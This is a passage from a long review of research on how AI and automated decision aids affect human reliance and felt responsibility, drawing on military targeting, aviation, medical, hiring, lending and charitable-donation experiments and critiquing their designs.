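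Differences in study design may explain some of the conflict. Each cadet used all three versions and gave a rating after each, which makes differences easy to notice and may have hinted at what the researchers expected. Faas and colleagues' participants experienced only one version. The cadets also rated responsibility for their decisions, and heard only a tone after each choice, while participants in the drone experiment rated responsibility for a crash they had just caused or failed to prevent. People who had an alternative can regret not taking it once something has gone wrong.

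In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers decided whether to attack targets near civilians, allies or infrastructure, sometimes with an AI recommendation. After each decision, they saw a picture of the result and rated how responsible they felt for the decision. The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and it was also lower under time pressure. The study did not measure intentional binding, so it is evidence about felt responsibility but not about the sense of agency.

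A six-point drop on a 200-point scale is small, and much smaller than the earlier one. Seeing the outcome may have reminded participants that the decision was theirs. The AI also gave its recommendation only after they had reviewed the details, so they may have already formed a view and treated the advice as a second opinion.

These results suggest that advice reduces felt responsibility a little, while taking away the last alternative reduces it a lot. Research on the sense of agency has found a similar pattern. Didion and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Coyle and others in which a low level of computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact, but high levels weakened it, even when the help let them reach their goals.

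### The moral buffer

In 2006, Cummings proposed an explanation for this kind of effect, focusing mainly on weapons and medical systems. The proposal was that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that "allows people to ethically distance themselves from their actions". The paper bases this argument on examples and other people's research, and each of the argument's several parts needs its own evidence.

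According to Cummings, people may come to treat the computer as a legitimate authority. Hospitals have used APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile, though its designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings feared that overworked staff would let a usually accurate recommendation become the default, and could then tell themselves that the computer had decided to end life support. People may also see the machine as an agent that can be at fault. Cummings cites Friedman and Millett's interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that even experienced computer users hold computers partly responsible for errors.

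Cummings also argues that distance from the victim can lower felt responsibility. An operator can launch a missile from over 1,000 miles away and see the target only on a screen. Cummings compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a "learner". By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the learner, and 35% refused when the learner was elsewhere and out of contact. Screen design might add to the effect. Cummings criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it could make planning an attack feel like a game.

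The experiments with cadets best support the claim about authority. Cadets felt less responsible when a computer recommended an attack or advised against one, although they still made the decision and their choices were nearly the same. This looks more like distancing than the drone experiment's result does, because drone participants with only one option had good reason to think that they could not control the crash. However, cadets who no longer had to estimate the risk had done less of the work, and their lower ratings may simply have reflected that.

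In the 2023 experiment, the proportion of attacks did not change significantly with the level of assistance, although a buffer should also make people readier to do harm. *Split-Second Decisions*, which describes a similar task for cadets and officers, reports more mixed results. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, and participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when they had the AI's help. Too much trust in the AI could produce this reliance without any moral distancing. Participants felt less responsible with the AI overall, but they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. If they adjusted it upwards, the buffer weakened in the cases where it would have done the most harm.

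There is little evidence that users hold the machine more responsible when they feel less responsible themselves. Faas and colleagues' participants felt much less responsible when they had only one option, but their ratings of the system's responsibility changed only slightly. Liu and Li's observers held the AI more responsible as its role grew, but they had taken no action that they might want to distance themselves from.

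None of these experiments tests the claim about distance, because participants in every condition sat in front of a screen or read a story. Researchers could test it by giving all the cadets the same recommendation but showing some of them video of the people near the target and the others only squares on a grid.

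## How information overload changes reliance and responsibility

The loan officer may be free to overrule the bank's AI model but have no time to find out whether she should. Information overload means having more information, or more simultaneous tasks, than a person can process in the time available. It can make checking take so much effort that people rely on the aid more and contribute less to the decision. Someone who had no time to learn the facts can also use overload as an excuse afterwards, saying that she could not have known better.

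In the ResQu model, a person's share of the decision falls when checking takes more time than she has. Suppose the AI model recommends refusal half the time. The officer can read 20 files properly in a day and overrules the AI model in one of every ten she reads, refusals and approvals equally often. On a quiet day 20 files arrive. She reads them all, overrules two and follows the AI model in 90% of cases, so her share is 0.47. On a busy day 200 files arrive. She reads 20, overrules two and accepts the other 180 recommendations without reading the files. She now follows the AI model in 99% of cases, and her share is 0.08, although she has worked just as hard as on the quiet day.

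A clerk with 200 paper files and no computer could also blame overload for a wrongful refusal. If overload makes people feel less responsible only because it makes them rely on the aid, it should have no such effect on people who decide alone.

### Overreliance with several tasks and with one

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early test of complacency in which 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. Dzindolet and colleagues noted that people over-relied on the system when its reliability was constant but not when it alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very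 efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

The manual tasks cannot fully explain the missed failures, because participants with the alternating system had the same tasks and still noticed more failures. They must have had some attention to spare. The experiments measured how well people detected failures, which is evidence about reliance but not about who was responsible for the failures they missed.

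Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, came to believe that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found it in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the aid's output was hard to verify. Comparing a warning light with a gauge takes a glance, but checking a diagnosis can mean going through all the evidence again. A single task can therefore overload a person if the aid's output is hard enough to check. Easy checking may explain why people who only had to monitor a simulated aircraft did so well.

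Few of the review's 40 studies reported whether the errors were significantly more common than in a control group, and only six came from health care. The evidence linking these errors to difficult checking comes mainly from comparing studies that used different tasks and aids. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that varied difficulty directly and did not find this link. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but participants missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. Neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected these mistakes.

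People may also check less simply because they have an aid. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants checked the safety of prescriptions less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors.

Experiments on time pressure have a similar complication. Salatino and colleagues describe one by Rieger and Manzey in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Participants accepted many wrong recommendations, but time pressure affected their performance with or without an aid, so worse decisions under pressure do not by themselves show that people rely on the aid more. An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft provides more direct evidence. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, and they noticed fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds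 than when they had 25.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators who handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could let automation take over any of them. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to use the automation when their workload was higher. Their stated trust in automation did not predict their use of it, though a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest relationship.

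The aviators also performed better the more they used the automation, so accepting help when they were busy was often sensible. Yet they did not report a lower workload when they used it more, perhaps because they spent the time they saved on the other tasks. Ranes and colleagues did not ask about responsibility, so the study can't show whether the busy aviators felt less responsible for their results.

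### Simpler information or a reminder of duty

If overload stops people from checking, an employer could give them less to read or remind them that the decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested both measures in their experiment on choosing job applicants. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played HR professionals filling two jobs, head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants.

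The dashboard's front page showed half the participants a single percentage for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages, and the researchers recorded how much they did so.

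The instructions also varied by group. A control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would be asked to explain their reasons. The third group's instructions therefore combined responsibility with accountability.

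| Instruction | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job | Checked because they felt responsible (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 2.64 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 2.70 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 3.50 |

The last column, the experiment's closest measure of felt responsibility, shows how far participants agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. Those who had read the reminder agreed more than the others, but they had not checked significantly more than the control group. They may have felt more responsible without acting on it, or they may have repeated the reason given in the instructions.

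The warning did increase some kinds of checking. Participants who read it did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions higher (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group). Two of the four questions behind that rating asked whether they had considered all the information or accepted the assessments without checking them, so the rating partly measures effort.

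Participants whose front page showed a single percentage instead of three ratings did as much checking elsewhere and chose about equally well, though they spent less time on that page in the first job (an average of 106 seconds, compared with 181). The paper recommends showing data that is less aggregated to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. Its results do not support that recommendation, but they do not show that a single score is safe either.

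The main difficulty is that few participants were probably overloaded. On average, every group chose more than four of the five best applicants, and the average times recorded for the dashboard's pages add up to about seven of the ten minutes allowed. An officer with 200 files, by contrast, may accept a reminder about her duty and still not have time to carry it out.

Accountability did help in a flight-simulation experiment from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings describes. People who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that earlier research may explain their own null result. In that research, people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

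### What an operator can know in time

In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Cummings, the controllers thought the airliner was descending towards them, when it was climbing and moving away. Their display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so they had to compare earlier and later readings and calculate the rate in their heads, on paper or with a calculator during combat.

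It is simple to work out that an aircraft is climbing if it is at 9,000 feet in one reading and 9,400 feet in the next. But a controller who is also following other aircraft has to remember the earlier figure, match it to the right aircraft and notice the difference before someone decides to fire. The crew could have known in the sense that the figures were available, but it is much less clear whether they could realistically have worked out the answer in time.

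Cummings reports that investigators found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware and blamed an inadequate and overly complex display. In this account, the crew did not follow a bad machine recommendation. The case illustrates how overload can keep people from knowing what they are doing, even without relying too much on an aid.

The Patriot shootings of 2003 involved both problems. Cummings writes that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that the operators lacked training in a complex system of "management-by-exception". In such a system, the computer's solution goes ahead unless a person stops it. The operators had ten seconds to do so. An operator who trusted the computer and one who was still trying to make sense of the screen would both have let the missile launch, so we can infer very little about trust from reliance when inaction counts as approval.

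Medical software can create the same problem, even when deadlines are less dramatic. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites research by Heudel and others that found automation bias was particularly strong under time pressure, in ambiguous cases, and where the software encourages people to accept its advice by default. If a doctor can agree with one click but has to open a second screen to disagree, disagreeing will be especially hard at the end of a crowded clinic.

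Neither military case includes a measure of how responsible the operators felt. Whether they deserved blame is a separate moral question that depends partly on who chose the displays and the deadline.

### Time pressure and felt responsibility

Few experiments vary load or time pressure and also ask people how responsible they feel. The clearest recent example is the 2025 experiment by Salatino and colleagues, in which Belgian cadets and officers decided whether to attack targets, with or without an AI recommendation. They had 15 seconds for each decision in some blocks and 4 seconds in others.

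On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 73.3 on average when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4. This drop of about 2.4 points was less than half the drop when they had the AI's help. It was slightly larger, from 73.8 to 70.3, in the moral dilemmas, where an attack could harm civilians but holding fire could lead to allied deaths.

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI too much, and suggest that their result supports this. But they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often participants followed the AI's advice, and they report no effect of time pressure on attacks. The responsibility ratings also combine decisions made with and without the AI. If time pressure lowered felt responsibility only through reliance, the drop should have appeared only in decisions made with AI help, and the researchers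 report no such pattern.

The result therefore fits the excuse better. Participants may have thought nobody could fairly expect a careful judgment in four seconds. They may also have felt that a hurried decision was less their own, which is closer to a weaker sense of agency than to an excuse. The experiment did not measure what participants thought they could have known, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

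The drop may also be an underestimate. When participants ran out of time, the next trial began automatically, presumably without a responsibility rating. The averages would then leave out the decisions where time pressure was greatest.

### Trust and load together

The study that most directly tested trust and load together measured only reliance. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), 40 Air Force graduate students and officer trainees directed simulated aircraft against an enemy. Half read that an attack on the computer system had cast doubt on the reliability of its recommendations. Within each group, half had a light load and the rest had about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle.

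Daly measured reliance as the proportion of recommendations that participants accepted. Participants could accept every current recommendation at once with a single menu item, while directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks. Reliance had a correlation of .68 with trust in the automation, but a heavy load weakened the relationship.

The weaker relationship between trust and accepting recommendations under overload could arise because busy people accept recommendations they doubt. Daly cites earlier work by Skitka and colleagues in which people used automated aids more as unreliable information became harder to verify. The relationship could also weaken if overloaded participants failed to accept recommendations they trusted, for instance because they did not click in time. Ranes and colleagues' result supports the first explanation, since their aviators complied more under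 load and trust did not predict what they did.

The table shows what one would expect from the effort of checking and from the excuse. The excuse gives no basis for predicting reliance, because people use it after the decision. Daly tested reliance in all four combinations of trust and load, but no known experiment has measured how responsible people feel in any of them.

| Trust | Load | Reliance if checking is costly (tested) | Felt responsibility if checking is costly (untested) | Felt responsibility if load is an excuse (untested) |
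|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Fairly high, with some checking | Moderate | High, because there was time to check |
| High | High | Highest | Lowest | Lowest, because there was no time to check and no reason for doubt |
| Low | Low | Lowest | Highest | High, because there was time to check |
| Low | High | Much higher than with a low load | Much lower than with a low load | Slightly lower than with a low load, because doubt was a reason to stop |

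The predictions differ most for people who distrust the aid and have too much to do. An officer who distrusts the model reads nearly every file on a quiet day but cannot on a busy one, so her share of the decisions falls steeply. If her felt responsibility follows her share, it should fall steeply too. But overload is a weak excuse for her, because she suspected that the model was wrong and could have told her manager that nobody can check 200 files in a day. She might even feel worse about a wrongful refusal than a colleague who trusted the model and had no reason to complain.

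In practice, trust and load may not be independent, since a heavy load can raise or lower trust, perhaps depending on how risky the task seems. Daly's warning also gave participants a good reason to rely on the system less, so it changed more than their attitude.

People may also fail to notice how little they have checked. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and others in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they reported less mental effort and more confidence, even when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A clinician who found the case easy is unlikely to think of overload as an excuse, even if she checked as little as the officer with 200 files.

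## How the stakes of the decision change the picture

The stakes affect how hard a person tries to check, within the limits that overload sets. Stakes are whatever depends on the decision, including harm to others and consequences for the person deciding. If a loan officer wrongly refuses an application, the applicant might miss out on a house, and the officer might lose her bonus or have to explain herself to an auditor.

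The harm a decision can do to others and its consequences for the person deciding do not always increase together. A bank that pays its officers for each file they clear gives them a reason to accept the AI model's recommendations without reviewing them, however much the applicants stand to lose. An applicant's loss may also give an officer a moral reason to accept responsibility, while the threat of punishment gives her a reason to deny it.

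### Two predictions about disuse

In Dzindolet and colleagues' framework, larger rewards and penalties lead people to make more effort and so rely less on the aid. This is sensible if the aid is poor, but it leads to disuse if the aid is good. Dzindolet and colleagues expected disuse above all in combat, where mistakes can kill. They thought misuse "may not exist at all" among such highly motivated people, and mentioned Gulf War soldiers who told interviewers they had turned off their automated systems.

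On the same page, Dzindolet and colleagues seem to predict the opposite, that high stakes reduce disuse rather than cause it. They are discussing the experiments in which most students chose to be paid for their own answers, even when they knew that the detector had done far better. They write that larger rewards or penalties "would have decreased disuse".

They don't discuss the conflict, but the design of the experiments suggests a way to resolve it. Relying on oneself usually takes more work than relying on an aid, and higher stakes make the extra work worthwhile. The students, however, had already judged all 200 slides and only had to choose whose answers would count, which took the same effort either way. Higher stakes could not have made them work harder and only increased what they stood to lose by choosing the worse set of answers.

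Suppose a student was right on 80% of the slides and the detector on 90%. With ten slides at 50 cents each, the student can expect $4.00 in coupons from their own answers and $4.50 from the detector's. If they choose their own answers because they like to feel in control, or think it fairer to be paid for their own work, that choice costs them 50 cents. At $50 a slide it would cost them $50, and more students would presumably choose the detector's answers.

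Both predictions can therefore be right. Higher stakes should make people rely less on an aid when they are deciding how much work to do, and more on a better aid when the work is already done. But the second effect requires people to know that the aid is better. Students who wrongly thought they were better than the aid would have had even more reason to rely on their own answers. Those who felt morally obliged to rely on themselves might also have refused the aid however high the stakes, especially if a mistake could hurt someone.

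The prediction about effort also has a gap, because working harder does not necessarily mean relying less on the model. An officer who studies a file carefully may find that the model is right and follow it. Extra effort should reduce both misuse and disuse if she uses it to check the model, and should increase disuse only if she uses it to replace the model's output with her own judgment. Dzindolet and colleagues did not vary the rewards in these experiments, and they called for tests in more combat-like conditions.

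### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, comes closer to those conditions. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in an essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the essay, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

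The researchers call this algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm. It resembles what Dzindolet and colleagues predicted for combat, except that they expected soldiers to prefer their own work, while these participants preferred another person's.

*Black Box Warfare* concludes that trust in military AI varies with the perceived stakes. But high stakes could also widen the gap in approvals without changing anyone's trust. Suppose an officer values the destruction of a real enemy position at 100 points and subtracts points for the expected harm to civilians, which will occur whether or not the enemy is there. She thinks that human analysts are right about 90% of targets and the AI about 85%. If the expected harm is 50 points, she should approve strikes from both sources, because 90 and 85 are both more than 50. If the harm is 88 points, she should approve the analysts' targets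 and reject the AI's. Her opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but the small difference between 85% and 90% affects her decision only in the second. (At 95 points she should reject every strike, and the gap would disappear again.)

It is also unclear how far approval measures reliance. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the study's abstract, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Approval therefore seems to depend partly on how much someone wants to attack. Caution lowers approval just as aversion to the algorithm does, since anyone who hesitates to kill civilians will reject a recommendation to strike. An aid that advised *against* strikes would distinguish the two, because participants who distrusted the algorithm would overrule it and attack more often, while cautious ones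 would follow it.

Shereshevsky also reports that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. The experiments compared information from an AI with information from people, so this result shows that participants did not defer to the AI more than to human officers, but they could still have deferred too much to both.

People viewed the AI more favorably when they had more detailed information about the targets. Shereshevsky writes that this information "eliminated" the gap, but the claim in the abstract is only that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. In the invented example, details that raised the officer's estimate of the AI from 85% to 90% would have closed the gap. That is an improvement only if the higher estimate is accurate. In the 2003 studies by Dzindolet and others, explaining why an aid might err increased trust in it even when that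 trust was unwarranted.

### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also studied people with military training, and found that they were better than civilians at resisting bad advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The civilians were of similar age and had also attended university, but they took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

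Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst usually then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, after which participants could change their own answer. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public did, in 3.9% of the trials analysed compared with 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

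Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, which would make disuse the bigger problem. These figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering easier trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, and the cadets had only about 520 easier trials with AI advice in total. Advice that is right or wrong at random would contradict them in only about half of those. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

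The experiment did not vary the stakes, so comparing cadets with the public can't show what higher stakes would have done. Cadets expect to make life-or-death decisions one day, but nothing depended on their answers in the experiment, and they received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey. They were also better at the task (77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public) and knew more about AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found less misuse among the cadets. They suggest that military education may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

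The cadets did not share the Israeli participants' preference for human sources, changing their answers about equally often for an AI (6.5%) and a human analyst (6.1%). The source's preparation mattered more. They switched in 8.5% of trials when they read that the source had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they read that this was still in progress. The stakes might explain the different results, since the aircraft task mentioned no civilians and the Israeli participants' preference was strongest when many civilians could die. But the tasks differ too much to be sure, because the cadets were revising their own answers while the Israeli participants were authorising an attack.

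### What approval says about responsibility

Both studies measured behaviour, either approving a strike or changing an answer. Neither measured how responsible participants felt or how far they held the AI responsible, and the results are consistent with several accounts of responsibility.

An officer might reject the AI's target because she would feel responsible for the civilian deaths and wants better evidence, or because she wants to protect herself. If a human analyst gives her bad information, the analyst can share the blame, but if the AI does so, she may have to face the inquiry alone. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project page by the same three researchers, names "accountability gaps" as one reason why personnel might prefer human assessments. Promberger and Baron's participants expected to feel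 less responsible if they followed a physician than if they followed a computer program, which is consistent with such a preference. Either motive would lead the officer to reject the strike, so we cannot infer from low reliance on the AI that she feels strongly responsible.

Belgian cadets in experiments by Salatino and colleagues felt less responsible when a computer advised them, even though they were deciding whether to launch attacks that could kill people on their own side. The experiments did not include trivial decisions for comparison, so the effect might have been larger or smaller with less at stake.

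### Having to justify the decision

Some military ethicists worry that decision aids reduce the personal stakes. As the Australian Army Research Centre describes their argument, soldiers who can blame their technology when something goes wrong have less incentive to prevent it and will take less care. In this argument, soldiers rely on the aid carelessly because they expect to escape blame, which reverses the usual order, in which reliance comes first and affects who is held responsible.

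If that is right, making people answer for their decisions should make them more careful. It did in the simulated flights that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied in 2000. Participants who had to justify both their strategies and their results made fewer errors with the automation, and Cummings adds that their overall performance also improved.

Cummings relates this to earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that people who expect to explain their judgments about others think in a more complex and self-critical way and are less influenced by the information they see first. When an aid gives its answer before a person has looked at the evidence, that answer comes first, so accountability might reduce automation bias even if people trust the aid as much as before.

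Other forms of accountability have worked less well. Professional pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable for their performance did not make significantly fewer errors. Neither did participants in the personnel-selection experiment who read that they would have to explain their choices. The pilots may already have felt accountable to passengers and employers, so an experimenter could add little further pressure. The participants choosing job applicants made few mistakes to begin with. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's participants had to justify both their strategies and their results, so their success does not show which obligation is enough.

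What people have to justify probably matters a great deal. In a flight simulator, someone who is accountable only for staying on course has no new reason to look at the gauges. At the bank, an officer who must name the figure she checked in each file has to open the file. But if the bank demands a written explanation only when she overrules the model, she can easily avoid writing one by agreeing with it. She would then rely on the model more, even though she is formally more accountable.

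Accountability should not be treated as a measure of felt responsibility, because people can meet an obligation to justify themselves by looking for a good defence. Whether "the model recommended it" is a good defence depends on what the person reviewing the decision thinks of the model. An officer may follow a recommendation she doubts if she expects to answer to a manager who admires the model, or reject one she believes if she expects to answer to a judge who does not. She could do either without feeling any more or less responsible to the applicant.

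### High stakes and little time

In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other, and the automated systems on board told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided. The second pilot had almost no time to choose between conflicting instructions from a person and a machine, with many lives at risk.

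*In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) uses this accident to introduce an experiment on the same kind of conflict. In the experiment, 126 students had to pick the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computerised map showed earlier bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity, which made one route look safest, but an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. After choosing, the students rated their trust in the map and the officer, the risk of the situation and their workload.

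Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more (a standardised coefficient of .23), but did not trust the map any less. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (−.25). Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people may not have the attention to work out whether a machine deserves their trust. If so, a person who is both worried and overworked would probably favour the human adviser, because the worry raises trust in the human and the workload lowers trust in the machine.

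The evidence for this is weak. The study varied neither risk nor workload and relied on the students' own ratings of both. Someone who disliked the map might have found the task harder for that reason. Answers to the workload questions were also inconsistent with one another (a reliability of .49, where 1 would be perfect), perhaps because one question asked about physical effort in a task done with a mouse. And the analysis did not test whether risk has a different effect on people with a high workload, which one would need to know to apply the findings to a crowded cockpit.

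Pearson and colleagues measured trust, but a 2012 study by Lyons and Stokes measured reliance, and its result points in the opposite direction. The study did vary the risk, and its 40 participants relied on the automation *more* when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues criticise it because it was small and the human's advice may have been inconsistent across trials. But the two results don't strictly contradict each other. A student may trust the officer more because the situation feels dangerous and still take the map's route because the map shows where the bombs went off. Hüholt's participants similarly delegated to an AI more often when the donations were real.

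A newer experiment, by Fahnenstich and others (2024), supports the idea that risk affects trust and reliance differently. It varied both the risk and the source of the advice. When the risk was high, trust in the AI declined relative to trust in a human, but the risk changed the trust people reported more than it changed their reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), which reviews this experiment and five other studies, also notes that researchers rarely make an AI and a person disagree on purpose, although people have to choose between them when they disagree.

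None of these studies shows what happens when high stakes make checking more important and a heavy load makes it impossible. In Dzindolet's framework, the stakes raise the importance of the result and the load raises the effort needed to get it, so the prediction depends on which effect is greater. That prediction assumes that more motivation produces more checking, but an officer who has time to read only 20 of her 200 files cannot read 40 just because the bank has doubled the penalty for mistakes. She can choose her 20 more carefully, perhaps starting with refusals that would make an applicant lose a home. Her overall share of the decisions would be just as small, but she would have more influence where a mistake does the most harm.

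That option isn't available if every case is serious. To illustrate how AI could change warfare, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with a system that produces fifty in a day. An officer would have more than three days to consider each target at the first rate, but less than ten minutes at the second, assuming an eight-hour shift, and somebody may die in every case. The reluctance that *Black Box Warfare* found in a survey experiment might not persist at that pace.

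Lavender is an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes *Black Box Warfare* on reports that many operators approved the system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator's quick approval would be weak evidence of how much the operator trusted the system, because commanders had already decided how much doubt to tolerate.

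People under time pressure do not always defer to the machine, either. In Cummings's account, a poor display led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down the Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues emphasise that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead. On their account, it was a case of disuse when the stakes were highest and there was almost no time to think.

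## Handing a decision to AI in order to feel less responsible

A loan officer may have time to read a file but not want to be the one who refuses a family their first house. If the bank lets her leave the decision to its AI model, she may do so because it is a relief, and only afterwards tell herself that the model is a better judge than she is. In that case, she relies on the model because she wants to feel less responsible, and trusts it only later, whereas in Dzindolet's account trust comes before reliance.

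Economists had already studied this motive with human delegates. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) in which some people preferred to hand a moral decision to someone else. Delegating made people act more selfishly, and third parties punished them less. Steffel and others later found that people also delegate when they have no money to gain, especially if they must choose between two bad options for another person. In that situation, they care more about passing on the responsibility than about the delegate's expertise.

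### A mosquito net or vitamin A

The donation choice that Hüholt offered to Americans and Germans was the second of two experiments. The analyses of the two experiments cover 5,639 people in total. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net to protect one child. Participants had 20 seconds to switch to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would supply vitamin A to seven children. If they did nothing, the default stood. Their pay did not depend on the choice. When the donation was real, the experimenters paid it out for one participant in ten.

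Before choosing, participants could hand the decision over, in which case they would never learn which charity got the money. Some could delegate to another participant, whose behaviour the experimenters would copy. Others could delegate to "an artificial intelligence", about which they learned nothing more. (It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated other people.)

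In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. Some participants had to choose a donation voucher to destroy instead of a donation to make, but this had no significant effect. People who found the decision very difficult delegated more often than those who found it very easy (23.7% compared with 9.8%), so delegating was probably not just a sign of indifference.

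Participants also did not avoid human delegates out of consideration for them. In a further test with 592 Americans, some read a notice in red type that the other person had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. About 11% delegated to a person whether or not they had seen this notice, while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

In the second experiment, delegating to the AI was again more common than delegating to a person (27.8% against 18.3%). Hüholt and Szech expected more people to delegate when the donation was real, because a real decision is a heavier burden. Delegation to the AI did rise, but delegation to a person fell. They suggest this is because people may think that if a human is going to decide, they should do it themselves.

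### Who feels less responsible

After the choice, participants in the second experiment rated three statements from 1 to 5: that they would like to be fully responsible for the decision, that they felt responsible for its outcome, and that they had a moral obligation to make it. Only the second strictly measures felt responsibility, but the main analysis combines all three. People who delegated to another participant scored 0.76 points lower than those who could have done so but decided for themselves. When the delegate was an AI, the gap was 1.00 points. Hüholt and Szech conclude that delegating to an AI goes with a larger reduction in responsibility than delegating to a person.

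The averages behind those gaps, calculated from the published estimates, tell a more complicated story.

| Combined responsibility rating (1–5) | Could delegate to a person | Could delegate to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decided for themselves | 3.97 | 4.13 |
| Delegated | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Everyone | 3.83 | 3.85 |

About two thirds of the extra gap comes from people who turned the AI down rating themselves as more responsible than people who turned down a human. People who delegated to the AI rated themselves only 0.08 points less responsible than those who delegated to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

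The bottom row is the most informative because the experimenters randomly assigned the type of delegate, while participants chose whether to use it. If delegating itself makes people feel less responsible, the group offered an AI should have a lower average, since more of its members delegated. But the two averages are practically equal. Perhaps people who already felt little responsibility were the ones who delegated, and more of them did so when offered an AI. Or perhaps using the AI did make people feel less responsible, while those who refused it felt more responsible than usual. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating lowers felt responsibility or whether people who feel and want less of it delegate more.

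### Thinking better of the AI

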